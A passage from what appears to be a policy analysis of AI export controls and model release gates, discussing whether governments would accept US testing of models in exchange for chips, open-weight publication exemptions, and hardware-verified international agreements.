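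The order had an effect only because the models were closed. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the exemption for published technology would also have given it a strong legal defence. The government might have had a better chance with an order sent to an American developer before publication, but the developer could argue that the exemption protects the act of publishing too. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights the following month without needing US government approval.

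### Would other governments accept such conditions?

There is little evidence that governments would accept a release gate in exchange for chips. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed countries outside the group of close allies the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each over three years, and offered up to twice that to any whose government gave the United States assurances. The rule's list of countries that had done so was empty. This is only weak evidence that governments were unwilling, because the rule was new and the next administration abandoned it four months later.

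Some governments have accepted conditions on where chips go. Malaysia, for example, introduced export permits for AI chips under American pressure. Letting a foreign agency decide whether a domestic company may publish its model would be a much larger concession.

China's government discouraged purchases of the American H200 chip even though the terms, which included screening remote users and accepting a cap on volume, did not mention models. It therefore seems unlikely to let American officials test Chinese companies' models in exchange for more chips. Chinese developers might be more willing, since they are the ones short of compute, but they need their government's consent.

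Using the leverage may also weaken it. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe how businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June without warning. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own infrastructure and keep open-weight models as a hedge. A country that follows this advice has less to lose the next time Washington restricts a model, and more reason to oppose any release gate on open-weight models.

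Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful about a negotiated system. They use a model of states' incentives to argue that an agreement built on flexHEG could be stable under reasonable assumptions, and they expect national intelligence agencies to help catch cheating, as they do with nuclear weapons. The model reduces each state's choices and the possible outcomes to two options, so it shows how such an agreement might last once states had joined, but it isn't evidence that they want to join.

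A release gate that China ran itself would require fewer concessions from Beijing. China's draft export controls on AI hacking tools suggest some interest in such a gate, at least for that danger. But American officials would have to trust Chinese tests. A shared set of tests, run on hardware that both sides could verify, might eventually make that easier.
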